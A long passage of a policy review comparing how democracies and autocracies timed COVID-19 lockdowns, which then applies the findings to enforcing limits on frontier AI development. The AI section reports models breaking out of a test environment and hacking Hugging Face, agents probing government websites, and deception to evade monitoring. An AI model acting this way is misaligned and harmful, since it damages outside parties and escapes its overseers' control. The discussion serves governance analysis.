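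The team then ran 3,696 models, varying the starting point, the regime measure, the definition of an event and the control variables. The lack of a pattern across them is good evidence that no single choice within that set had hidden a large effect. But the models all use the same countries and the same tracker, so they are not independent tests, and an error in the tracker's dates would affect all of them. Even if regime type had no effect, about 185 models would show a significant difference by chance at the usual 5 percent threshold, so the scattered exceptions deserve little weight.

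The fuller models of restrictions may also have hidden part of a difference between regimes, because they adjusted for the country's stringency score on the previous day. If autocracies had acted quickly on schools and travel, their scores would already have been high when they closed workplaces, and the models could have attributed the closures to earlier strictness instead of regime type. But the simpler models without that adjustment led to the same conclusion, so the adjustment does not explain the result.

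The team also asked how soon governments lifted their restrictions, and again found no difference between regimes. This finding is more tentative because many countries still had restrictions in force when the data ended in June 2021. For those countries, the data show only that restrictions lasted at least until then.

### Leaders' backgrounds

Some commentators had attributed countries' responses to their leaders' backgrounds, crediting Germany's to Angela Merkel's doctorate in quantum chemistry. The Hertie School's *Are women leaders or those with science backgrounds better at tackling the pandemic* summarises an early test of such claims by Joachim Wehner and Mark Hallerberg. They collected data on 188 leaders in office in January 2020 and had records of the pandemic response for 169 of their countries. Those countries' leaders included 15 trained in science or medicine, 13 women and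 17 populists. None of these traits was systematically related to how soon a country first locked down, though with groups this small, only a large difference would have shown up reliably.

In *Regimes, leaders, and lockdowns*, Wehner and Hallerberg (2025) also examined regime type and health ministers' backgrounds across 188 countries. They found that democracies locked down faster than autocracies and that leaders' personal traits again mattered little. The first finding contradicts the expectation, described in their archive *Replication Data for "Regimes, Leaders, and Lockdowns"* (2025), that autocracies would be faster because they had fewer institutional constraints and more coercive power.

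They did find that countries whose health minister was a doctor were less likely to lock down, the only trait that mattered. Wehner and Hallerberg suggest that having a doctor in the post made it easier for hesitant leaders to justify delay, which fits Cronert's argument that leaders can shift responsibility to experts. The finding would also fit a simpler explanation, that doctors were more confident that hospitals could cope or more worried about the harm from a lockdown. The data on ministers' training don't record cabinet discussions, so they cannot show which explanation is right.

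Cronert agrees with Wehner and Hallerberg that democratic institutions did not hold democracies back. How closely their findings on lockdowns agree depends on whether the term includes school closures. Both studies found that democracies closed schools earlier than autocracies, but Cronert found no such lead for stay-at-home orders.

Despite these results, *Political orientation and COVID-19 policy preferences during the early pandemic* (2025), a comparison of China and South Korea, still treats as established the older view that democracies generally need more time to decide. South Korea fits this view poorly, since its early testing and tracing were among the fastest in the world.

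### Stringency in 2021

*Differences in NPI strategies against COVID-19* (Redlin, 2022) conflicts with the studies above more often than any other later study. NPIs, or non-pharmaceutical interventions, are measures against the virus other than drugs and vaccines. Redlin used daily data for 173 countries between January 2020 and October 2021, and concluded that democracy and strong institutions had made lockdowns milder and slower.

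The evidence on stringency comes from a regression that relates each country's daily index to its new cases, its vaccination rate and whether it had "good governance", defined as above-average institutions on the World Bank's six governance indicators. Countries with good governance scored 3.5 points lower on the index, with cases and vaccinations held constant. That difference is less than a quarter of a standard deviation, and the Oxford team warned against reading much into single-digit differences.

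Good governance also differs from democracy. Only one of the six indicators, voice and accountability, measures how far people can choose their government and speak freely. The others cover areas such as corruption and the quality of the civil service, where an autocracy like Singapore scores very well. Redlin reports that higher scores on each indicator, taken separately, were associated with lower stringency. That includes voice and accountability, the indicator closest to democracy, but countries that score well on one indicator tend to score well on all of them.

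When Redlin let the effect of governance differ between richer and poorer countries, good governance alone lowered stringency by only 0.7 points. In high-income countries with good governance, the combined difference was about 3.6 points. Milder rules were therefore mostly found in countries that were both rich and well governed, which could rely on vaccines, home working and good hospitals.

The period matters even more, because the regression includes only days with vaccination data, 20,258 of about 105,000 daily stringency scores. Vaccination began in most countries in 2021, so hardly any of those days can come from the first wave. Redlin's estimate is best read as describing how strict governments were a year into the pandemic, when voters and courts had had time to object.

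The claim about speed has less support. Redlin measured how strongly stringency was related to case numbers from 1 to 12 weeks earlier. Worldwide, the relationship was strongest after three weeks, and it peaked sooner in richer countries. Redlin did not make the same comparison between democracies and autocracies. Redlin based the idea that strong institutions delay action partly on earlier work by De Simone and Mourao, who had found that countries with more wealth and stronger rule of law tended to lock down later after their first cases. That result is in tension with Redlin's own finding that richer countries responded faster.

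### Stringency in the first wave

*The value conflict between freedom and security* compares early stringency over the right months, February to June 2020, but in only 20 democracies and 20 autocracies. The average score was 56.3 in the democracies and 57.4 in the autocracies, a difference too small to matter. This may still be compatible with Dempere's finding that the most democratic countries had the mildest rules, because an average over all democracies can hide differences between them.

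The study's regressions suggest that this is what happened. Among autocracies, each additional point on V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index, scaled from 0 to 100, was associated with a stringency score 0.9 points higher (standard error 0.29), after adjustment for income, health care and public values. If two autocracies were one standard deviation apart on the index, the less repressive one would therefore score almost 8 points higher on stringency. Among democracies, each additional point on the index was associated with a stringency score 0.26 points lower (standard error 0.13) after adjustment for public values alone, but this difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for income and health care.

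Each group has 20 countries, so these estimates could easily change with a different sample. But they agree with Lundgren and colleagues' finding that weak democracies were the most likely to declare a state of emergency. A peak in the middle of the scale would also explain why the averages for democracies and autocracies are so close.

The study was mainly about whether governments followed public values. It used the World Values Survey, mostly conducted before the pandemic, in which people chose between freedom and security. About 34 percent chose freedom in the average democracy and 28 percent in the average autocracy. Among autocracies, stringency scores were 0.5 points lower for each additional percentage point of people who preferred freedom. Among democracies there was no clear relationship. The researchers argued that autocracies had responded to their citizens' wish for security,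 while constitutions and courts constrained democracies whatever their citizens preferred.

The figures do not establish that contrast, because the difference between the two groups was not significant when the researchers tested it directly with an interaction term. A relationship can be statistically significant in one group and not in another without differing significantly between them. People in autocracies may also tell an interviewer that they prefer security because it is the safer answer, so a high score for security could reflect repression as much as public opinion.

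### How the starting point changes the ranking

The later studies differ in several ways at once, so it is hard to tell which choice produced which result. The simplest difference is when they start counting the time to lockdown. Suppose Country A has its first case on 25 January and locks down on 17 March, while Country B has its first case on 13 March and locks down on 20 March. Country A locks down three days earlier, but 52 days after its first case, compared with 7 days for Country B.

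| Days until lockdown, counted from | Country A | Country B | Faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January, the WHO's declaration | 47 | 50 | A |
| The country's own first case | 52 | 7 | B |

Both counts are correct. Country A had a known case for 52 days, but 44 of them passed before Italy's national lockdown, when hardly any government outside China was considering one. Country B's first known case came four days after Italy's lockdown, so its seven days may reflect luck more than good government.

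The virus reached several rich democracies early, so autocracies can look faster when speed is measured from each country's first case, even if they did not act earlier by date. Sebhatu and colleagues measured from the first case and found that stronger democracies acted more slowly, while Cronert measured from a common date and found that they acted faster.

Cronert's stratification largely solves the problem. Because A and B had their first cases on different days, the model never compares them. It compares A with countries such as Country C, which also had its first case on 25 January but locked down on 12 March. C was five days faster than A on either clock, since each clock started on the same day for both countries. However, many comparisons rest on small groups, and a country contributes nothing if no other country had its first case on the same day. Cronert got similar results when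 grouping countries by week or not grouping them at all, so the small groups do not seem to explain the finding.

The choice of starting point cannot explain all the differences in findings, however. The 186-country study used both starting points and found no difference between regimes with either. Lins and colleagues counted from the first case and also found no difference for stay-at-home orders.

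A smaller inconsistency concerns the date on which the count ends. Cronert gives Britain's school closure as 47 days after its first case on 31 January, which counts to the announcement on 18 March. Counting to 23 March, when the closure took effect, gives 52 days. The five-day difference is roughly half the gap that Cronert estimated between Turkey and Chile. A study that mixed announcement dates with effective dates could therefore produce or conceal an effect if one kind of regime tended to give more notice.

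### What counts as acting

Britain and Singapore look slow if the measure is school closures and fast if it is testing and tracing. Gauffin, Östergren and Cederström (2025) show in *The global response to the pandemic* that this problem is general. They applied a clustering algorithm, which groups countries with similar records, to 16 policies from the Oxford tracker for 2020 to 2022. It identified four strategies that differed in the type, intensity and timing of policies. One, common in high- and middle-income countries, relied on strict containment and limits on movement. Another, found among developed welfare states, focused on public health. A researcher who times a single restriction will therefore rank governments partly by which strategy they chose.

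The studies' results for separate measures contradict each other less than their conclusions do. For stay-at-home orders, Cronert, Lins and colleagues, and the 186-country study all found little or no difference between democracies and autocracies. They disagree most about schools. Cronert found that democracies had a clear lead in closing them, while the 2023 team found no such lead, even in versions of its analysis that used the same V-Dem index, counted from almost the same day and included any closure, however limited.

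Several differences between the studies could explain that gap. Cronert corrected the dates of school closures by hand, while the 2023 team used the tracker's dates uncorrected. If errors in those dates were random, they would make a real difference harder to detect. Cronert also adjusted for how far the virus had spread in neighbouring countries, and ended the analysis on 7 April 2020, while the 2023 team continued to June 2021. However, nearly every country had closed its schools by April 2020. Cronert published the data and code, so rerunning that model with the uncorrected dates would directly test whether the corrections matter. If democracies still appeared faster, the choice of model would explain the gap.

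Averages of the stringency index combine the severity of rules with their timing and duration, so they measure something different from speed or severity alone. Redlin's finding that well-governed countries had milder rules in 2021 is therefore compatible with Cronert's finding that electoral competition led to faster school closures in March 2020.

### Which countries are in the sample

Sebhatu and colleagues found that, in the OECD, a ten-point increase on V-Dem's 100-point democracy scale was associated with a hazard of adoption about half as high. Cronert found that, worldwide, an increase of about the same size on the same index was associated with a 35 percent higher hazard of school closure. The two results describe different parts of the scale. In effect, Sebhatu and colleagues compared Denmark with Greece, while Cronert also compared Chile with Turkey and Egypt. Both results could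 be right if governments act faster as countries first move away from autocracy, but slower as they approach very strong democracy. In that case, neither result could be extended to the other study's countries.

Cronert had to leave out countries with no usable data on confirmed cases, including North Korea and Turkmenistan, two of the most secretive autocracies. Any study that needs a case count will omit governments that deny having the virus, although they are the clearest examples of autocracies suppressing information. China, the best-known example of an autocracy that acted fast, is also missing from Cronert's timing models because it acted before the point at which they start measuring time. With 170 countries left, these few omissions could not have reversed the result, but they narrow the range of autocratic behaviour that the study can describe.

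### Adjusting for income and effectiveness

Whether to adjust for government effectiveness depends on the research question. Suppose all democracies have capable civil services, all autocracies have poor ones, and both groups close their schools after 45 days. Without an adjustment, democracy seems to make no difference. But if elections shorten the delay by 8 days and capable officials lengthen it by 8, the adjusted estimate will show democracies closing schools 8 days sooner. Both results are true. The unadjusted result describes how the two groups behaved in 2020, and the adjusted result describes the effect of elections in a country with a given civil service.

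If democracy itself makes government more effective, part of the delay that Cronert attributes to effectiveness is an indirect result of democracy, and adjusting for effectiveness makes democracies look faster than they were. The adjustment is appropriate if effective government came first, as it did in states that built their bureaucracies before they extended the vote.

This choice can explain only part of the difference between the OECD result and the worldwide one. By Cronert's ratios, a country one point more democratic than another would have half its hazard only if its government were also about 2.4 points more effective on the ten-point scale (1.35 × 0.68²·⁴ ≈ 0.53). Among OECD countries, effectiveness probably does not rise that steeply with democracy.

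Fear of overwhelmed hospitals may have hastened lockdowns in countries with weak health systems, whatever their form of government. Gutkowski (2021), in *Lockdown Responses to COVID-19*, found that countries with poor sanitation and weak hospitals locked down as fast as they could, while political rights and civil liberties did not explain the timing in a sample of 128 countries. A study that ignored health capacity would tend to find that poor countries acted fast, and since many of them are autocracies, it could wrongly attribute their speed to their form of government. This is less of a concern for Cronert's estimate for democracy, which held up after adjustments for effectiveness, income and hospital beds.

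### Relying on reported cases

Nearly all of these models use confirmed cases to measure how serious the threat was. Cronert's results did not change even when assuming that the least democratic and least effective countries, 17 percent of the total, had reported their cases a week late and counted only half of them.

The check is mild, because missing nine cases in ten, which was common when tests were scarce, is a much larger error than missing half. However, the likely error works against Cronert's conclusion. Concealed cases make autocracies look faster than they were, which makes the finding that they were slower more convincing.

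Adjusting for reported cases gives the same undeserved credit to governments that tested few people. It treats a low count as a reason for waiting, even where both have the same cause. The problem can be political, as when Egypt's minister argued that a closure would amount to admitting a pandemic.

Deaths are harder to miss than infections, but they come weeks later and governments can conceal them too. A calendar date is the only starting point for measuring speed that no government could manipulate.

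### Matching the design to the question

To find which governments acted first after a common warning, a study should count from a fixed date, include governments that acted before their first case, and adjust for as little as possible. The evidence on this question does not favour autocracies. Wehner and Hallerberg found that they acted more slowly than democracies, and the 2023 team found no consistent difference.

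Finding out which governments acted at an earlier stage of an outbreak requires comparing countries that the virus reached at about the same time. Cronert's stratified model does this better than counting days from the first case, which makes countries that were hit late look faster. The model still depends on each government's testing.

Cronert's study is the most careful attempt to separate the effect of electoral competition on the timing of restrictions from the effects of wealth and administrative capacity. Its findings on competition and participation are hard to explain as a side effect of income, and they apply most clearly to school closures. The argument that democracies hesitate to restrict personal liberty has to be tested on curfews and stay-at-home orders, and the best-supported finding is that regime type made little difference to when governments imposed them.

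Competing-risks models separate how strict a government's steps were from how long they lasted. Comparisons of average stringency scores are more useful when they cover only the first wave and allow for a peak in the middle of the democracy scale. Redlin's data are suited to studying how governments behaved once vaccines gave them an alternative to restrictions. A proper comparison of democracies and autocracies in that period would require a direct measure of regime type and data that run until the last restrictions ended, which in China was not until the end of 2022.

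## 2020 to 2026: what lockdowns can show about enforcing limits on AI development

AI safety researchers began drawing lessons from the pandemic in 2020, before most of the research on lockdowns and regime type existed. They asked whether governments would act in time on a danger that experts had warned about, and very few compared democracies with autocracies. The lockdown studies can therefore be applied to AI only by analogy, and the analogy is much stronger in some respects than in others.

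### Krakovna's lessons and the objections

In *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020), the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna compared the pandemic to a "slow takeoff", in which AI transforms the world over years instead of suddenly. Krakovna used Paul Christiano's definition, under which takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, so even a slow takeoff would be extremely fast by historical standards.

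Krakovna argued that governments mostly wasted their chances to learn from earlier outbreaks, act on warning signs and agree that COVID-19 was serious. The lessons of SARS did not fit a virus that people could spread without symptoms. Western governments had at least a month's warning from China, but most did not use it to stock up on protective equipment or expand testing. People were still dismissing the virus as "just like the flu" as late as March 2020, so to act in time, governments had to act before there was a consensus and risk seeming to overreact. A slow AI takeoff should give institutions similar chances, including time to learn from weaker systems, but Krakovna concluded that it may not be much safer than a fast one unless institutions improve.

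Some readers thought this too pessimistic. Most governments took about two months to act, from mid-January to mid-March. That was too slow for an epidemic that could nearly quadruple in a week, but it would be fast enough for a problem that develops over years. However, governments acted because of a visible crisis, and AI may not produce one until it is too late. Readers also pointed out that developers can decline to build a dangerous system, whereas governments in 2020 had to contain a virus that already existed. Efforts to prevent pandemics before 2020 would then be a fairer comparison, but hardly a more encouraging one, since Stasavage cited evidence that American voters reward disaster relief but not preparedness.

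Another objection was that the virus appeared suddenly, as AI would in a fast takeoff. Krakovna partly agreed, saying that the response during 2020 was most relevant to a takeoff lasting months, while the poor preparation before 2020 was most relevant to a slower one.

In a later review of the post, Krakovna stood by the analogy. Britain had delayed locking down against the Alpha variant because its politicians did not want to cancel Christmas. Governments generally reacted faster to Omicron than to the original virus, which Krakovna took as a hopeful sign that institutions improve with practice. But Canada and Britain banned travel from affected countries when Omicron was already spreading at home. A new variant of a familiar virus is also about the easiest warning to recognise, so the improvement might not extend to an unfamiliar kind of AI failure.

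*Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks*, another post from 2020, is more about how it feels to face a possible catastrophe. It mentions a message from 27 February, when the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of the virus reaching billions of people at 19 percent.

### Regime type in writing about AI risk

Krakovna did not ask whether autocracies had responded better than democracies. Writers who connect regime type with AI risk tend to discuss China alone. *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (2023), by Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, begins with the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. It blames the disaster on a flawed reactor and operators' mistakes, made worse by "authoritarian crisis bungling". This resembles Stasavage's argument that autocracies can hide a threat, but one nuclear accident cannot show how often autocracies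 mishandle technology or whether democracies do better.

Counting AI accidents would not answer the question either. Every major AI lab had reported cyber incidents by August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A country whose developers report their failures will look more dangerous than one whose developers hide them, just as countries that tested widely seemed to have worse outbreaks.

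*The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an article in the *Journal of Democracy*, connects China's pandemic response with AI more directly. Beijing judges local officials by targets for keeping order, which gives them strong incentives to manipulate the figures. When they go too far and the public reacts, Beijing abruptly loosens control, as it did when it ended its "zero COVID" policy in late 2022. The article is about controlling citizens, not AI developers, but the incentive could be similar. A local official who wants a new data centre to succeed has little reason to report that it is breaking a limit.

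### Few developers instead of billions of citizens

Limits on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, would apply to far fewer people than lockdowns, which needed billions to change their daily habits. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier labs, and a government could also impose duties on chipmakers and the owners of large data centres.

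An order that binds so few parties can take effect much faster than any lockdown did. The Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release* reports that Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026. The letter ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Within hours, one of them was no longer available on the company's website. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that Anthropic cut off all customers to make sure it complied.

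However, the order concerned access to finished models, and any customer could see whether Anthropic had obeyed. Training happens out of public view, so the order provides little evidence of how well a government could limit it.

A small number of parties also makes each breach more serious. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others, and 70 percent of the population avoids all contact. Each infected person among the rest then infects about 0.9 others (3 × 0.3), so the epidemic shrinks even though 30 percent of people ignore the rules. A limit meant to stop anyone from building a dangerous system fails if even one developer builds one. If each of five developers independently has a 90 percent chance of complying, the chance that all five comply is 59 percent (0.9⁵).

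The lockdown studies estimated average compliance, finding for example that the same rules reduced movement about 20 percent less in autocracies than in democracies. For a limit on AI training, the average matters less than whether the least willing developer complies. There is also no obvious equivalent of mobility data for measuring compliance with such a limit. Citizens' trust could affect whether voters support a limit, but it would not make a company follow one.

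Open-weight models change this. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can download and modify it. In November 2026 the programmer Simon Willison described on his blog how he ran one such model, Qwen 3.8 27B, on a laptop (Willison 2026). If an open-weight model were close enough to the frontier for twenty groups to develop it into a dangerous system, and each group had the same 90 percent chance of complying, the chance that all twenty complied would be only 12 percent (0.9²⁰). A ban on using or modifying a published model would have to bind everyone with a suitable computer, so the evidence on trust and enforcement during lockdowns would be relevant again. A government can avoid this enforcement problem only by acting before the developer publishes the weights, because it cannot recall the copies.

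### Detecting a breach

An AI training run is much harder for authorities to observe than a crowded street or an open restaurant, and its developer can describe it as something else. In a September 2026 letter to the US Senate, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations complained that neither the public nor lawmakers could meaningfully judge whether AI companies were keeping their own safety commitments (ARI, 2026).

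OpenAI's pauses illustrate the difficulty. In August the company disclosed that it had paused some training for two weeks (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). One reason was that in July its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave another reason, early evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might reach the "critical" level for cyberattacks in the company's own safety framework.

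The second pause became public on 25 September. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that the pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on federal websites. But OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October and attributes it to a research model gaining limited internet access. If those dates are right, outsiders learned of the pause five days after it began. Anyone measuring how quickly OpenAI responded would have to rely on the company for the dates of the warning and of the pause's start and end.

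OpenAI has since disconnected frontier training from the live internet, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. These controls make a model easier to contain, but they do not stop a company that has decided to keep training.

Governments could monitor computer chips instead, since frontier training needs very large numbers of them, but chips can be smuggled. In December 2026, members of Congress questioned Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, about chips diverted to China through a company called Megaspeed (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Huang denied knowing about the diversion.

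The importance of detection depends on the penalty, as it did for citizens in Besley and Dray's model of compliance. Suppose a secret training run is worth $2 billion to a developer and the fine is $5 billion. A developer that cares only about money will comply if it thinks the chance of detection is at least 40 percent. If the fine were $20 billion, a 10 percent chance would be enough. A government with few inspectors could therefore rely on heavy penalties, but only if it were willing to impose them on a company it regards as a national asset.

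### Weak feedback and no end date

During lockdowns, governments received new infection figures every day. The figures were incomplete and late, but they showed within weeks whether an outbreak was growing. Incidents give AI developers some feedback too, and both of OpenAI's pauses followed incidents. A period without incidents is hard to interpret, because it could mean that the limits are working, that the danger was small, or that a model's behaviour has gone unnoticed. Knock and colleagues could estimate the effect of an earlier lockdown because they had a tested model of how infections spread, but nobody has an equally well-tested model of how AI could cause a catastrophe.

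A limit could instead be based on capabilities, which developers can measure before any harm occurs. The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in the US Congress, would let the government require companies to set and follow limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. Regulators could then monitor capability scores, although these are only a proxy for risk.

Lockdowns also had an expected end, when infections fell or vaccines arrived. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* discusses halting some kinds of AI work until there is strong confidence in their safety, which could mean never building systems that are inherently unsafe. The decline in compliance during lockdowns is a weak guide to how compliance with such a halt would change. Citizens grew tired, ran short of money or became less afraid, whereas a company would give up revenue and perhaps its lead over competitors. The financial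 pressure to break a limit could grow as computing gets cheaper and the forbidden system becomes easier to build.

The 2026 restrictions were too short to test any of this. The U.S. government lifted its export controls on Anthropic's models after 18 days, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), and OpenAI's pauses each lasted two weeks or less.

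### Acting on uncertain warnings

The lockdown research is more useful for understanding how governments act before they know how serious a threat is. Later studies of timing found that democracies overall acted no more slowly than autocracies, or acted faster, so democracy need not prevent early action on AI. But Cronert argued that democracies closed schools faster because voters would blame leaders for deaths. That motive may be weaker for AI, where the worst harms are still hypothetical.

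Britain's experience suggests looking at which powers a government already has. Britain locked down under existing public health law, and the US government also needed no new law to act against Anthropic. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes how the Trump administration had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI before Anthropic announced Mythos and its hacking abilities in April. The order came about two months later. Congress was slower, and *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September. How quickly a democracy appears to act therefore depends on whether one measures executive orders or legislation.

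As in Britain, acting quickly meant less scrutiny. The US government did not publish its order to Anthropic, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes, so outsiders could not check the evidence for it. They also cannot tell whether the danger had passed by 30 June or the government had changed its mind.

By early December there were three serious frontier AI bills in Congress. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim et al.). The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The revised FRONTIER Act, the least prescriptive, would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, the strictest, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models even before staff use them.

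Under the SAFE AI Act, the commerce secretary would almost immediately gain emergency powers to halt development, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. This resembles the choice Stasavage described between emergency powers and building up capacity for prevention. The government could use the emergency powers during those 18 months, but most of its new evaluation system would not yet be in place. None of the bills is law. Meanwhile, the White House's AI task force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

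### Copying other governments

Governments seem to have copied one another's lockdowns, and something similar is happening with AI rules. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that frontier developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks. A Carnegie Endowment (2025) analysis found that bills in California, New York and Michigan all included such a requirement. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a single framework to show how its practices fit both California's law and the EU's code of practice. A company that operates across jurisdictions can thus make it easier for governments to adopt similar rules.

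The copies are not exact. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares a draft federal law, the Great American AI Act, with the laws of California and New York. The draft's definition of a critical safety incident does not require actual harm, so it could cover near misses. But the definition leaves out cases where a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring, which may be the kind of warning regulators would most want to hear about.

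A developer gives up little by publishing a safety framework. Copying a halt to training would be harder, because the incentives differ from those in the pandemic. A lockdown protected a country's own people even if its neighbours did nothing, whereas a country that stops training gives up an advantage and is still exposed to whatever its rivals build. President Donald Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was far ahead of China. In the same week, Condon reported, Trump had agreed with Xi Jinping to share information about the dangers of AI.

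AI developers face the same problem. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, but *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) noted that agreement could be difficult. A common rule could help developers that want to slow down, much as an order to close offices could have helped Japanese employees who feared being the only ones to stay at home.

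### Announced rules and enforced rules

The stringency index counted an order in full even if the government never enforced it, and a list of AI laws would have the same defect. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that an approval requirement for new models is only as strong as the agency that evaluates them. In the United States this would be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. State capacity could therefore matter as much for AI limits as for lockdowns, though AI limits would require a small team of technical experts rather than a large police force.

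The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, and the first duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, were due to apply on 2 August 2026. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. As with lockdowns, whether the EU acted early depends on whether one counts the date it adopted the rules or the date they became binding. These duties mainly concern how people use AI, so they would have done little to limit frontier training even if they had applied on time.

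China has had binding rules for longer. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023. Companies whose public services could influence opinion had to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. But the measures exempted organisations that developed models without offering them to the Chinese public. They limited what the public could see much more strictly than how powerful a model a company could train, so they are poor evidence that an autocracy is more willing to limit AI development.

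China's AI safety body is not an enforcement agency either. A separate Carnegie Endowment (2025) study describes it as a coalition of existing institutions that advises the government and represents China abroad.

*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) found that Chinese policy had swung between control and growth since 2017, depending on how the leadership saw the country's economy and its technological position relative to other countries. China was an autocracy throughout, so regime type cannot explain those swings. American policy also changed within a single administration in 2026. The effect of regime type cannot be separated from that of being ahead or behind in AI, because there are only a few governments to compare.
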